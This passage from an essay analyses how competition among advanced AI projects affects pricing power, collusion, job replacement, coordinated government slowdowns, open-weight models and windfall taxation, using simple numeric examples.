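Buying one rival gains the leader little if another is close behind. If the next one leaves 20% of the work to people, the leader's rent rises only to $216 billion. An open-weight model is an even bigger obstacle, because the leader can't buy back the copies people have already downloaded. That model limits the leader's price as long as those people have enough compute to run it, even if its developer goes out of business.

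A rival could also choose to stop competing, as OpenAI pledged in its Charter to do in some cases. Keeping that promise might make AI safer, but it would also remove a competitor that holds down the leader's price.

Instead of merging, projects could secretly agree on a high price. Suppose two projects have equally good AI that costs $1 an hour to run, and they agree to charge $40. If each serves 50 employers, each makes a profit of $1,950 an hour. But if one cuts its price to $39 and wins all 100 employers, its profit rises to $3,800 an hour. Each therefore has a strong reason to break the agreement and undercut the other, much like the firms that agree not to automate in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

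A shortage of compute would make such an agreement easier to keep. If each project has only enough chips to serve at most 50 employers, neither gains anything by cutting its price. An agreement is also easier to reach and monitor when there are fewer rivals, so one between two or three large projects is more plausible than one among ten.

### Why many projects are harder to stop

Rivals give customers some protection. A firm that can switch to a nearly equal system has less to fear from a supplier that raises its prices or cuts off access, as Cursor's owners found when OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models. But a choice of suppliers doesn't help workers whose jobs every supplier's system can do.

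Competition could even lead to more people losing their jobs. Suppose one worker costs $50 an hour, another costs $10, and an AI that can replace either costs $1 an hour to run. A project without rivals has to charge every employer the same price. If it charges $49, it replaces only the first worker and makes $48 an hour. If it charges $9, it replaces both but makes only $16, so it chooses $49 and the second worker keeps her job. If a rival drives the price below $10, it becomes worth replacing her too.

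Close rivals also make AI harder to slow down, because if engineers, customers or suppliers refuse to deal with one project, its rivals can take over its business. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes many developers in many countries as locked in competition. He thinks that without a coordinated global slowdown, commercial and geopolitical rivalry drowns out concern about what AI means for humanity.

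Suppose ten countries each have a project past the threshold, and each government has a 90% chance of stopping its own. If their decisions are independent, the chance that they stop all ten is 35%, compared with 90% if only one project exists. In reality, their decisions would influence one another. A government that expects others to go ahead has less reason to stop its own project, while one that sees the others stop may feel safe enough to stop too.

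Each government would need to know what the others were doing. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and others, sets out a plan for delaying AI that far exceeds human ability, in which the United States and China become very open with each other about their AI research. Lawfare explains that the aim is to prevent a race that could end in catastrophe. Such openness would be easier to arrange between two governments that each controlled a few projects than among dozens of projects that anyone could start.

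Open-weight models make it even harder for a government to contain the technology. Models that can run on a gaming computer's graphics card are at most about a year behind the best AI on several tests, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a government could shut down every large project a year after one crossed the threshold and still find copies of a similar system on its citizens' computers. But those computers couldn't run enough copies to replace most workers, so a government could still slow mass replacement by restricting large data centres.

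Competition also changes how a government can share out the gains. A Windfall Clause on profits above $1 trillion would collect nothing from ten projects that each made $50 billion. Most of the savings from AI would instead go to the projects' customers, as profits for employers or lower prices for consumers. To help people who had lost their jobs, a government might have to tax those profits, consumption or compute rather than rely on one very rich company.

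Rules work better against many projects when they apply to something all the projects need. A limit on sales by the chipmaker TSMC, for example, would affect nearly every project that needed new chips. Rules for employers also work regardless of the number of projects. A rule that a hospital keep a doctor for each patient applies whichever AI the hospital buys. The East Coast dockworkers' ban on full automation would bind the ports even if a hundred companies offered to automate them.
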